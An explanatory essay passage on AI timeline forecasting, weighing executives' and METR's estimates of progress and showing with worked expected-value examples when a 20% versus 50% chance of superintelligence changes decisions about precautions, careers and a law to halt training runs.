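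Whether that second forecaster should have trusted the companies more depends on how often the companies would have made such claims if the claims were false. Executives gain when investors think their products are about to transform the world, and employees often own shares. For this reason, MIRI puts little weight on company leaders' public predictions, although it finds it notable that they talk about five or ten years rather than 20 or 50. Suppose an executive would predict superintelligence soon 90% of the time if it were near, and 60% of the time if it weren't. His prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise a forecaster's probability from 20% to 27%.

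Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, which is a reason to use a higher ratio, at least for predictions a year or so ahead. Companies also have an incentive to understate their progress, because reporting very fast progress invites regulation. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the company's acceleration.

METR's estimate deserves more weight than an executive's because METR has access to inside information but does not share the company's financial interest. METR's staff had seen the removed evidence when they estimated that progress had roughly doubled, so their estimate already includes it. A reader who accepts the estimate and then raises it on the assumption that Anthropic hid something alarming is counting the same evidence twice. A reader who relies only on the published evidence should be less certain than METR's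 staff, but has no particular reason to think the true figure is lower.

Insiders also know much more about some questions than others. They can see how fast their unreleased models are improving, but they can't yet see whether the improvement will continue once AI does the research, because that hasn't happened anywhere. If Anna accepted METR's measurement in full and raised the chance under her plain-trend model from 25% to 40%, her forecast would go from 38% to 43% with her weights unchanged. To raise her forecast much further, she would have to put more weight on the feedback model, and an insider's opinion is weaker evidence for doing that.

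Deferring to insiders wouldn't tell her which side to take anyway. Erdil works at Google DeepMind and is much less confident of an intelligence explosion than Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI before he published *AI 2027*.

### When the difference between 20% and 50% matters

A precaution is worth taking if its cost is less than the probability of the danger multiplied by the loss it would prevent. Raising the probability from 20% to 50% therefore changes the decision only when the cost is between 20% and 50% of that loss.

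| Cost, as a share of the loss prevented | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Worth taking | Worth taking |
| 30% | Not worth taking | Worth taking |
| 60% | Not worth taking | Not worth taking |

Ord compares a government minister who hears about AI timelines to a mayor who learns that there is a 20% chance that the volcano beside her town will erupt next year. She shouldn't plan as if the volcano will stay quiet just because experts consider that credible. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists this mistake as treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. An evacuation plan takes little effort compared with the lives it could save, so the mayor needs one at 20% as much as at 50%. Moving the whole town permanently might make sense only at 50%.

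In decisions about AI, other uncertainties can matter more than when superintelligence arrives. Suppose a safety measure costs 10% of the loss it is meant to prevent, but has only a one in four chance of working. It is then worth taking only if the probability of the danger is above 40%, so the choice depends on whether that probability is 20% or 50%. If the measure were certain to work, it would be worth taking at either probability. The threshold is also 40% if the measure is certain to work but superintelligence has only a one in four chance of causing the loss. Two officials who agree on 50% for superintelligence can easily disagree by a factor of ten about these other numbers, while 50% is only two and a half times 20%.

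People planning their own work face a similar calculation. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord considers writing a book that needs about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within that time. If the book would be worthless afterwards, this risk reduces its expected value by 20%. A 50% chance would halve it. If the author's best short project is worth 60% as much as the book would be without the risk, the book is the better choice at 20% and the short project is better at 50%. If the short project is worth only a third as much, the book is better in both cases. Ord thinks large gaps between someone's best and second-best options are common, and guesses that a project needing five to ten years would remain the best choice about half the time.

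A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* replies that work aimed at AI arriving early usually remains useful if it arrives later, while work aimed at a late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. If so, the short project is a better choice than this calculation suggests, even for someone whose estimate is 20%. The argument is strongest for work such as testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and weakest for plans that depend on who currently runs the White House or the leading companies.

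Waiting for forecasters to agree is unlikely to help, since both MIRI and Ord expect the timing to remain unclear until superintelligence is very close or already here. A government could instead draft a law now that would let it halt large training runs, and decide later whether to use that power. Drafting the law takes few resources and is worth doing if the probability of superintelligence within a few years is 20%. At 50%, the government would have a much stronger case for using the power before the next generation of models finishes training.
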